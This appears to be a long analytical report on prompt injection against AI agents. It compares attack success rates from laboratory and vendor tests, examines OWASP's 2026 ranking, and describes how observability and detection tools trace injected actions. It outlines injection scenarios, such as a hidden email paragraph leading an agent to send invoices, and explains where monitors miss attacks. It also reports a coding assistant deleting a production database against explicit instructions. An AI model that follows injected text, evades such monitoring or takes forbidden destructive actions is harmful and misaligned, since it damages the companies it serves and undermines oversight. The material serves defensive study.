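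The same browser test is better evidence for auto mode than the Trajectory Labs comparison, because attacks in this test succeeded when auto mode was off. Turning it on cut successes against Fable 5.1 from 29 to zero. Against the older Fable 5, the success rate was 6.04% without auto mode, and only one attack succeeded with it. These attacks, too, were developed on Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode.

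### When the attacker gets better

The same system card shows how much the attacker's skill matters. Gray Swan trained Shade, an automated attacker that improves through trial and error, on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. When Opus 5 reasoned before acting, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, and 27 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success.

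Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's detectors, which scan incoming text for injected instructions, reduced the success rate to 18.21% of attempts, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

Anthropic calls this "a highly permissive threat model", since Shade had practised on the test scenarios and real attackers typically don't know the target's set-up. That objection is fair for a custom agent inside one company, but weaker for a product that thousands of companies use in much the same form, because an attacker can get a copy and practise on it. The 91% shows that the low figures depend on the attacker staying as weak as the one used to measure them, though it is not a forecast for any real deployment.

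Anthropic screens requests to its newest models for signs of hacking and hands suspicious ones to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, so these results don't all come from the model named. In the test with the stronger Shade, Fable 5.1's overall attack success rate was 56.87%, but about 64% of its requests had gone to the older model, and every successful attack was among those. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups can't be compared fairly, because the screening determined which requests went to each model. The combined rate is the relevant one for a company buying the product, because the company can't choose which model handles a hostile message.

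### Figures from the laboratories

The system card compares companies using a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 fixed attacks. Gray Swan built the benchmark with model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan took the attacks from its public competitions, selecting ones that worked on more than one model.

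| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Within 15 attempts, 9.2% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% succeeded against most others. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating a computer through the screen, where 4.1% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in ordinary tool use. An agent that uses business software through its programming interfaces is less vulnerable than one that operates the same software through the screen.

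Opus 5 had a lower attack success rate on an earlier edition of this benchmark. The figures Schneier reproduced in July were 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. By September, the rate within 15 attempts was 4.8%, but the two results are not directly comparable because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and had begun to include answers from the older fallback models.

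Anthropic has since released newer models, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September figures describe the previous generation.

OpenAI has published less detail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says the company reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, just under 3% of indirect attacks succeeded. VentureBeat compared what the laboratories had released by spring 2026 and described OpenAI's test of the earlier GPT-5.5 as internal. The test used known attacks on one type of connection, and OpenAI gave a single score with no breakdown by number of attempts. VentureBeat found no prompt injection figure from Google for its Gemini 3 models.

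Anthropic looks worse because it publishes more. A buyer who compares OpenAI's 3% with Anthropic's 91% would conclude that Anthropic is more vulnerable, but the tests that cover both companies show the opposite.

### Tests by companies that sell protection

Outside testers usually report much higher rates than the laboratories do. Many of them also sell protection against the attacks they measure.

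The most up-to-date source is *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard PromptArmor published in late 2026. PromptArmor sells assessments of the risks that AI suppliers pose to their customers. The company took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. In one task the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include data theft and ransomware.

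Across the 21 models in the original set, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. The full list now has 22 models. The success rate was lowest against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 at 10.0% each. It was highest against xAI's Grok 4.5, at 91.4%. The margins of error are about four percentage points for the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, so a second run could easily change the order of those three, but it could not easily change the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

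PromptArmor advertises that FrontierBreach has the leading success rates against every provider's best models. Security companies benefit from reporting high attack success rates, while model developers benefit from reporting low ones, and each designs its own tests. Their results can differ without either cheating, because a developer can test with old attacks that its models already resist, and a security company can keep only the attacks that still work.

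Two other vendors' tests of business agents gave higher figures. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), of StackOne, which connects AI agents to business software, tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 215 scenarios across 24 services such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. Without a separate guard, attacks succeeded 32% to 81% of the time. The scenarios are deliberately unclear about what the user has authorised. This is realistic, since the accounts agent has the same trouble with any supplier's request, but it makes the correct response harder to determine. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026), writing for the AI security company Alice, found that each of eight leading models failed on most of 147 scenarios from seven industries.

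One widely repeated figure, 11%, is the share of agents rated highly exposed but well defended, not the rate at which attacks succeed or fail. It comes from the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a review that scored 100 commercial and public agents on how many ways an attacker could reach them, how much damage they could do, and what defences they had. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported in its headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". But an agent with little exposure would be left out of the 11% even if it were the safest of all. The article calls the review independent without naming its publisher, so readers can't check for a commercial interest.

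AIRQ is still useful for comparing the risks of different kinds of agents. Its reviewers rated coding agents and computer-use agents as the riskiest because they combine broad access with constant exposure to outside text. A success rate doesn't measure access or exposure. For example, a 1% success rate against an agent that can move money is worse than a 10% rate against one that can only read a calendar.

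### One model, six results

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, July | Tuned on Opus 4.7 | 0 of 720 attempts, with auto mode |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | Past competitions | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | Past competitions, enlarged set | 0.4% at one attempt, 4.8% within 15 |
| Shade, earlier version | Trained on the test scenarios | 2.68% of attempts, 0.39% with detectors |
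| FrontierBreach, late 2026 | PromptArmor's own research | 10.0% |
| Shade, stronger version | Trained longer on the same scenarios | 90.93% of attempts, 18.21% with detectors |

No single number in this table would be adequate as Opus 5's attack success rate in a company's risk assessment. The table also doesn't show how much each difference in method affects the rate, because several change from one row to the next. Varying one at a time would help. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes an adaptive method along those lines, drawn from a study of 14 models.

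Models' rankings are somewhat more consistent across tests than their attack success rates. Three of these tests included both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5 in all three: 0% versus 5.83% with each product's automated reviewer, 2.0% versus 20.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's July benchmark, and 10.0% versus 33.3% on FrontierBreach. Anthropic published the first two comparisons but was not involved in the third. Buyers can reasonably use such tests to choose between models if both models were given the same test.

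### A thousand attempts at one in a thousand

The 0.1% attack success rate against Fable 5.1 is for a single attempt, but an attacker can send many emails at little cost. If attempts are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail at that rate is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, which gives the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success.

Measured success rates are lower than the formula predicts because real attempts are not independent. For Opus 4.5, a 4.7% success rate at one attempt would imply a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%. Some attacks don't work on a given model, however often the attacker repeats them.

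That is less reassuring than it looks, because successes cluster too. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes where agents summarise the mail. If the email is ineffective, nearly all the agents ignore it. If it works, it may work on a large share of them at once, since they run the same model with much the same instructions. The average can be one success per thousand whether successes are independent or clustered, but when they are clustered, many happen at once. A sensible attacker would also have tested the email beforehand.

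Sending many different attacks at one company is riskier for the attacker because, as Anthropic points out, repeated attempts make detection more likely. This protects the company only if it logs failed attempts and someone reviews them.

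## Why is prompt injection ranked first when few incidents are recorded?

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a widely used ranking of the security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). The edition released in August 2026 ranks prompt injection first, as did the previous two (OWASP, 2026). For this edition, OWASP combined a vote of practitioners with thousands of recorded incidents, giving the vote three times the weight of the incidents. Prompt injection ranked first because of the vote, and would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

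Few incidents may be recorded because attacks are rare, or because they are common but go unrecorded. A company deciding how much to spend on this threat needs to know which, because in the second case it could already have suffered an attack.

### How OWASP made the list

Earlier editions relied on the vote alone. For 2026, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to sort them by type of risk, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that in three years this was the first time OWASP had enough data to affect the decision.

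The project leaders gave the vote three quarters of the weight so that one noisy year of incident data would not override a consensus. They thought the remaining quarter was enough for the incidents to move an entry up or down a tier where the gap was wide.

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intent |
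| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | Damaging actions by a system with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised models, data or components from other parties |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with data that the model learns from or retrieves |
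| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs or disrupts the service |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible output that people or software act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of developer instructions, tool descriptions and similar hidden text |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects text for the model |
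| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Passing the model's output to other software without proper checks |

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the practitioner vote and the incident data agreed on sensitive information disclosure, and that excessive agency was a leading risk in both. They differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, yet rose only two places.

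Prompt injection must have won the vote by a wide margin. It ranked eleventh at best in the data, so if OWASP had averaged ranks, with a weight of 0.75 on the vote and 0.25 on the data, it would have scored no better than 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. An entry that was second in both would have ranked above it with a score of 2. OWASP presumably combined scores instead. If those scores were on a common scale, prompt injection could rank above another entry only if its lead in the vote was more than a third of its deficit in the data.

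The word "incident" can also refer to either a product flaw or a harm. A vulnerability database lists flaws in products whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, is listed in one despite having no known victims. A harm database lists things that happened to people. Adding the entries in both doesn't give the number of attacks or victims.

### Six explanations for the low count

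OWASP attributes the mismatch to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it argues that teams fight prompt injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The public count therefore understates the risk.

Other explanations would produce a low count too, and they have different consequences.

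| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Teams stop most attacks (the defence effect) | Companies' logs contain many blocked attempts, and attacks succeed more often where defences are weak |
| Databases file attacks under the damage | Many records of data disclosure or excessive agency turn out to begin with an injection |
| Databases suit ordinary software bugs | Products with public code have many records, while hosted services and custom agents have few |
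| Victims don't notice | Outsiders find most cases, often late, and counts rise when companies log more |
| Few people are attacking yet | Little hostile text is in circulation, most of it is crude, and the amount grows once attacks pay |
| Practitioners overrate the threat | Counts stay low even where detection is good and attackers have a motive |

### Are defences keeping the count down?

Some failed attacks never appear in any database. The failed injections by hackerbot-claw are public only because a target and a security company wrote about them. A company that blocks an attack has little reason to report it as a vulnerability.

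But researchers keep breaking into agents, both in contests and in products that companies use. Defences good enough to keep criminals out of most business agents should have stopped more of the researchers too. The comparison is imperfect because researchers mostly publish their successes. OWASP's claim is also about "mature teams", which may protect their agents better than the average company does. But if so, more incidents should have been recorded at less mature teams.

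OWASP's explanation also fits poorly with the incident data on sensitive information disclosure. Companies have worked for decades to prevent data leaks, yet leaks still rank high. For the explanation to hold, defences would have to suppress injection far more effectively than leaks, even though injection is the one without a complete fix.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If defences explain why few incidents are recorded, then most of the protection must come from limits around the model. OWASP recommends such limits, advising developers to assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model and to restrict what it can then do. Where these limits work, an injection can succeed against the model without causing anything worth reporting.

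Invicti concludes that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working", but the evidence doesn't support going that far. On this reading, no count could lower the ranking, because a high count would be evidence of danger and a low one evidence of defensive effort. Figures on blocked attempts from a broad range of companies would test Invicti's conclusion.

### Attacks filed under the damage they did

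OWASP's categories overlap. Excessive agency, the third entry, covers damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave, according to a guide to the list by Respan (2026), a company that sells testing and monitoring for AI agents. An agent that deletes files because of a hidden instruction therefore fits both excessive agency and prompt injection, the first entry.

EchoLeak fits at least three categories. It was a prompt injection, it disclosed data, and it relied on software that fetches links automatically, which the 2026 edition puts under improper output handling. A database could reasonably list the Cline attack as a supply chain compromise, since it ended with an altered package. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record a single label, they had to pick one of these categories, and records often describe the damage in more detail than the cause.

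This would help explain why disclosure and excessive agency rank high in the incident data, but accidents would also raise their ranking. In a typical disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine, users enter sensitive data by mistake and the model later reveals it to someone else. The rankings don't distinguish such cases from attacks. To tell them apart, someone would have to go through the 6,639 records again and mark cause and outcome separately.

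OWASP could not classify 1,075 records, or 14% of the collection, which adds some uncertainty. A record too vague to classify may well describe an incident whose cause nobody established.

### Databases made for software bugs

A vulnerability record normally names a product, the affected versions and a fix. Prompt injection often fits this format poorly, which may be why PipeLeak had no CVE number when it became public. If a company builds an agent only for its own accounts department, nobody else needs to install a patch, so a flaw in that agent will probably never enter a public database.

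Recorded flaws tend to be in the software around the model. Help Net Security gives two examples from coding agents. In Cursor, an attacker could tamper with the environment where the agent ran commands its owner had approved in advance. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent's own output could change the boundaries of its sandbox, the closed-off area meant to contain it. Hostile text would be an obvious way to exploit either flaw, but each is also a conventional bug that a vendor can fix, and whoever classifies it could easily record it as one.

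This can't be the whole explanation, because a false answer isn't a conventional software bug either, yet misinformation came near the top of the incident data, presumably through the harm database. The difference may be that people misled by a chatbot often find out and complain, while it's possible that nobody notices when hidden text makes an agent send last year's invoices to a stranger.

### Attacks that nobody notices

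The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, produced by six agencies, gives several reasons to expect undetected attacks. Agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and their tools may act outside the monitored area. A compromised agent could use those tools to extract data without being noticed.

No published account of the disclosed cases describes a company's own monitoring finding a successful injection. This is weak evidence, because most of the successful injections were tests by researchers, who knew about them before anyone else could. The Cline case is more informative, because an unauthorised attack there went unnoticed for 20 days and was discovered through its consequences.

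Stolen data is easier to miss than stolen money. If an injected instruction changed a supplier's bank details, the accounts department would probably find out when the supplier asked why it had not been paid. If criminals had been diverting many payments through agents, some cases should have surfaced by now. But a victim who didn't think to check the agent might report the theft as ordinary invoice fraud.

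If a large share of attacks goes unnoticed, companies that improve their logging will record more incidents at first, so an increase after a company installs an observability tool would not be evidence that the tool had failed.

### How much hostile text is on the web?

A low count could also mean that few people are attacking. Researchers have measured this on a large scale only on the web. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,300 embedded instructions, most of them in about half of a public web crawl from October 2025. The phrases they searched for also appear in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so they reviewed the 31,206 matches from all their sources, some individually and some in groups of similar cases. Just under half were real instructions to an AI system.

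The crawl alone contained 12,075 of these instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. In about 81% of cases, the website's own operator had added the instruction. Only 220 came from people posting on somebody else's site, for example in a forum comment. Any stranger can do that, just as any stranger could have sent the email in the accounts department's inbox.

Few of the instructions looked like attempts to steal anything. The most common aim, found in 8,894 cases across all sources, was to disrupt whatever system read the page, nearly always by making it produce garbage. Another 2,632 told the system to abandon its task for no clear purpose. Only 13, on ten websites, were attempts to obtain data, and nine of those targeted only the system's hidden instructions. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases.

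Most of the instructions injected into web pages would not have worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the input included the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

So there is good evidence that serious attackers were scarce on public web pages in late 2025. But the study could not cover email, support tickets or sales forms, which web crawlers cannot read and which are more natural routes into a business agent. An attacker who wants one company's invoices has no reason to publish the hostile text on a public page. The crawl also predates the payment scams that Zscaler found on websites and the criminal tools that came to light in the summer of 2026. A count that is low because there are few attackers could rise quickly if those scams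 and tools turn out to be profitable.

### Do practitioners overrate it?

Advait Patel, creator of the security tool OWASP DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and focus on, while the incident data reflects actual harm. Prompt injection is the oldest and best-known weakness specific to language models, so people may vote for it because it is familiar. There is also a commercial interest. OWASP's September announcement (2026) lists several security companies among the project's sponsors, including WitnessAI, which sells protection for AI systems. The voters may still be right, but their judgement isn't independent evidence that attacks are common.

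A vote about risk also concerns what could happen. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, at a security conference in June, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. Practitioners have good reason for concern, because in tests a strong enough attacker still succeeds against the best models. Prompt injection may deserve first place even if few criminals have used it so far, because nearly every product has the weakness and no vendor can fully remove it.

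Two of the six explanations follow from how incidents are recorded, so they almost certainly account for part of the low count. Attacks are filed under the damage they cause, and many don't fit the databases at all. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this lowers the count. The shortage of attackers is the best measured of the six, though only for the web. OWASP's own explanation has the least direct evidence, but the vote alone was enough to keep prompt injection in first place.

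### A headline that points the other way

In June, two months before the new Top 10, OWASP published a report on agent security. Help Net Security covered it under the headline that prompt injection "still drives most agentic AI security failures in production". That claim seems to directly contradict the incident data.

The main support for the headline is that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) released this list, which is separate from its LLM list, in December with input from more than 100 contributors. According to Respan, the LLM list covers a model as one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that can call tools, carry memory between sessions and affect other systems. Many real incidents are on the border between the two, so OWASP advises people to read both lists. The accounts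 agent, which has access to payment records, falls mostly under the agentic list.

The link to six of the ten categories means that an injection can lead to those kinds of failure, but it doesn't show how often one does, or that injection causes most incidents. Several of the article's own examples had other causes. It opens with LiteLLM, software that many agents use to reach language models. In March 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release backdoored versions, which people downloaded nearly 47,000 times in about three hours. In another case, the publisher of a tool for agents released fifteen clean versions and then added a line of code that stole data. In a third, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database in 2025, against explicit instructions and with no attacker involved.

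Prompt injection can lead to most kinds of agent failure and still be recorded as the cause of few incidents, because the ranking and the records are compiled differently. OWASP's agentic mapping starts with a technique and traces the harm it could do, while an incident database usually starts with the harm. Whoever writes the database entry may never learn which technique led to it.

### What the government agencies concluded

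The joint guidance from the six cyber security agencies does not rank prompt injection as the top threat, although some summaries say it does. The agencies first mention prompt injection as an example of the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models, and illustrate it with a phishing email that causes an agent to download malware. They mention it again as a danger of letting agents read outside data, and later alongside jailbreaks and data poisoning in a passage on malicious exploitation.

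The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Prompt injection is not one of them. The one they call "a key concern" is privileges, because an agent's access determines how much damage it can do. When they sum up the main risks in their conclusion, they list privilege escalation, emergent behaviour, structural dependencies and gaps in accountability, but not prompt injection. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many of the agents that companies now run.

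The agencies are not reassured by the shortage of recorded attacks. They warn that threat intelligence about agents is still developing, which can leave serious gaps. Existing frameworks, including OWASP's 2025 list, focus on the weaknesses of language models, and industry reports focus on people misusing AI platforms, so both can miss attacks specific to agents. The agencies want governments and the large AI developers to compile and share information about these threats.

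Their emphasis on privileges matches the part of OWASP's list where the vote and the incidents agree. Michael Bargury, who analysed the Cline attack and co-founded the agent security company Zenity, says in OWASP's announcement that the agreement is clearest on excessive agency and that this "tells enterprises where to start". A company can narrow an agent's permissions without first settling how common injection is, because narrow permissions limit the damage from both attacks and ordinary mistakes.

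There is less agreement about how to limit the damage. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, accepts OWASP's advice in principle but expects security teams to respond by adding another approval step or gate in front of the agent. He told ReversingLabs that this won't work because an agent generates its behaviour anew on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather have companies detect failures quickly, trace their exact cause and adapt the system to prevent them from recurring. This requires a usable record of what the agent did.

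## What does observability tooling record, and what can it detect?

Observability tooling records an agent's work as spans, each covering one operation, such as a call to the model. A span holds the operation's name, its start and end times, some other details, and a reference to the operation that started it. These references link the spans from one task into a trace.

### From tool call to alert

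In an ordinary run, the accounts agent fetches the supplier mail, looks up a supplier, changes its payment terms and sends a confirmation. The recording software produces a trace with ten spans. One covers the whole task, four cover the tool calls, and five cover model calls, because the model runs once before each tool call and once more to report back to the employee.

Observability software sends its records to a store, where engineers can search them or view them on dashboards. Honeycomb, an observability company, offers a timeline that groups the spans and traces from one conversation. Security staff usually work in a different system, a SIEM (security information and event management), which collects records from across the company and raises alerts. Unless someone forwards the traces to the SIEM and writes rules for them, the engineering store can hold a complete record of an attack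 that no security analyst sees.

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. This works for finding slow or faulty software, because a fault that affects many tasks will show up in the sample. Attacks are rare, though, and a company that keeps a random 10% of its traces will discard about 90% of those that contain an attack.

### What a default trace leaves out

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for these records, so that one vendor's dashboard can read what another vendor's software recorded. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, document searches and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the format to agents. By default, the recording software should capture facts about each operation but not the text involved.

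| Operation | Typically in the span | Only if the company opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model, provider, number of tokens in and out, why the output ended | Developer's instructions, full input, full output |
| Document search | Data source, any error | Search query, list of documents found |
| Tool call | Tool name, description, any error | Arguments (such as an email's recipient), result (such as the mail fetched) |

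Suppose the agent follows the hidden paragraph in the supplier's email and sends out last year's invoices. A default trace would show that the agent fetched mail, opened some files and sent an email, but it would not include the hidden paragraph or the recipient's address. Investigators might find the address in the mail server's logs, but if someone had deleted the supplier's email, they might never learn why the agent sent the invoices.

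Opting in doesn't guarantee a full record either. The software may shorten long messages, and the entry for a retrieved document is only required to contain an identifier and a relevance score. If the owner of a retrieved web page has since edited it, the identifier leads to different text from what the model read.

The fields that OpenTelemetry lists for these three operations also don't identify the person the agent acted for or the account whose permissions it used. One field holds a conversation number, which helps if the company can match that number to a login. A company that wants the identity in every span has to add it.

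Traces may omit some tool calls, because application code often runs the tools itself and developers have to add recording by hand wherever automatic recording doesn't cover them. In EchoLeak, the employee's software sent data out in a web request while displaying Copilot's answer, so a trace of only the model and tool calls could have missed it.

The format is also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. In the meantime, older recording software is supposed to keep its existing format unless someone switches it. Two agents in the same company can therefore record the same fact under different field names, and an alert rule written for one may miss the other.

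### Keeping the full text

OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving text out by default: the cost of storage, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. Many companies can afford the storage. Suppose a firm's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, each after one model call. If the context averages 20,000 tokens, or very roughly 80,000 characters, storing every model input takes about 8 gigabytes a day, or 3 terabytes a year. Much of this is duplicate text, because the model receives the whole conversation again at each step.

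Sensitivity is harder to deal with. The store would hold copies of supplier contracts, customer complaints and anything else the agents had read, including any passwords in tool results. Engineers investigating a slow agent don't need to see this text. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in separate storage with its own access rules and putting only a reference to it in the span. The security team can then open the text when investigating an incident.

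Logs also need protection from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

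### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and these duties don't apply yet. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers, and the organisations that use the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of a log only for certain biometric systems, so it doesn't settle whether companies must keep full prompts for other high-risk systems.

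These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as in development.

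Many business agents will fall outside these rules. An agent that updates suppliers' payment terms is unlikely to be high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants probably is. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, includes an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The new duties also don't apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline unless their design later changes significantly.

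### Four uses of the same record

Companies can use records of agent activity to reconstruct an incident afterwards, raise an alert during one, block an action before it runs, or improve the system later. Only blocking prevents the first harmful action. A blocking check may use the same information as an alert, but it has to intercept the model's tool call and decide whether to allow it before it runs.

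An alert is more useful when staff have time to act before the harm occurs. If the accounts agent emails the invoices to a stranger, an alert a minute later can't bring them back. But when the agent changes a supplier's bank details, no money is lost until the next payment run, which may be days away. At Cline, 20 days passed between the hostile issue and the release of the altered package. An alert on the first day could have prevented the release if staff had replaced the right keys.

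Reconstructing an attack can similarly limit later harm. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a web page gets a coding agent to register the attacker's access key and, a few steps later, clear its own working memory. An auditor who notices only the memory deletion can trace the attack back, discover the key and revoke it. Developers can also use the reconstruction to find and remove the permission that made the attack possible.

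### Finding the source of an attack

AgentTracer automates this kind of investigation. It starts from a suspicious event and finds the user request that preceded it. A language model then infers which actions that request authorised, including supporting steps such as finding a file before sending it. Finally, AgentTracer traces the unauthorised actions back to the outside text that triggered them.

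To test AgentTracer, Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful attacks with normal logs from five months of use, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. A typical attack involved about three tool calls. Of the 600 attacks, AgentTracer correctly attributed about 97% to prompt injection, and for about 94% it found the exact log line where the hostile text entered. In a smaller comparison, the general-purpose agents Codex and OpenClaw searched the raw logs and found the right line about 70% of the time, but they recovered less than half of the attackers' steps.

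So a good record can make an attack traceable even among months of normal work. But AgentTracer can start only after someone has noticed a suspicious event and supplied it. It also requires logs of the user's request, the model's reasoning, and the tool calls with their results, and a default trace leaves out much of this.

The method looks for the cause between the latest user request and the event. If the agent saved the hostile instruction to memory during an earlier task, the search might find only the saved note and not the instruction's original source.

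### Signs of an injected action

An alerting system first has to detect the event. One sign is an unusual destination, such as an email address the company has never written to. Another is the use of a tool the task didn't need. For example, an agent asked to update payment terms has no reason to open last year's invoices. A third is an action that nobody can trace back to the user's request.

Some detectors learn what is normal from the company's own history. *TraceAegis* (2025) extracts rules from past traces of normal work and flags new traces that break them. Other detectors, such as Meta's AlignmentCheck, use a language model to compare each new step the agent takes with the user's request and flag any that serves another purpose. AlignmentCheck doesn't give the monitoring model the results of tool calls, so that model doesn't read the hostile email itself.

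All three signs also have innocent explanations. Every new supplier is a new destination, and an agent that fails to find a file may try a tool it doesn't normally use. Tracing actions to the user's request is difficult when the user has delegated the details. For example, an employee who asks the agent to deal with the morning's mail hasn't mentioned payment terms, and the change from 30 days to 45 comes from the supplier. AgentTracer addresses this by letting a document fill in only what the user left open. If the user asks an agent to pay a bill, the bill may supply the payee and the amount but no new tasks, though the check can't establish whether the bill is genuine.

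### When the log looks legitimate

In a hypothetical scenario from the six agencies, an attacker hijacks a procurement agent through a minor tool. The agent ordinarily approves payments, and each log entry carries its own trusted identity, so a rule that looks for an unknown account or a forbidden tool would not detect the attack. The other agents in the scenario don't detect it either, because they have come to trust the procurement agent's actions without checking them.

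The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that detection systems typically look for departures from normal behaviour, so they can miss an attacker who uses stolen credentials to pose as a genuine agent until something plainly abnormal happens.

The fraudulent approval differs from a normal one in its cause, which a log of actions alone doesn't include. The agencies therefore recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. They also recommend giving each agent its own identity and having several independent monitors check its reports against system logs. With that information, an investigator could see that the approval followed a message from the compromised tool, but only if they examined that particular approval among all the others.

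### Five attacks in 100,000 calls

Suppose attackers inject five of the 100,000 tool calls that the firm's agents make each day. A detector with a 95% catch rate and a 0.4% false-positive rate would flag an average of 4.75 of the injected calls, along with about 400 of the other 99,995. The security team would receive about 405 alerts a day, of which about five, or 1.2%, would be real.

If p is the share of calls that attackers injected, c the catch rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

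cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

Statisticians call this share the detector's precision. When p is tiny, false alerts outnumber real ones unless f is tiny too. Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly change the firm's result. For half of its alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 21,000.

At five minutes each, 405 alerts take nearly 34 hours to review, which is more than a full day's work for four people. Reviewers would dismiss about 84 alerts for every one that mattered. Using the same detector to block calls would remove the delay, but it would also block about 400 legitimate actions a day.

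The firm can do better by checking only calls that could do serious damage, such as sending files to a new address or changing bank details. Suppose there are 2,000 of these a day, including four of the five injected calls.

| What the detector watches | False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 calls | 0.4% | 405 | 4.75 | 1.2% |
| 2,000 risky calls | 0.4% | 12 | 3.8 | 32% |
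| 2,000 risky calls, harder to judge | 1.3% | 30 | 3.8 | 13% |

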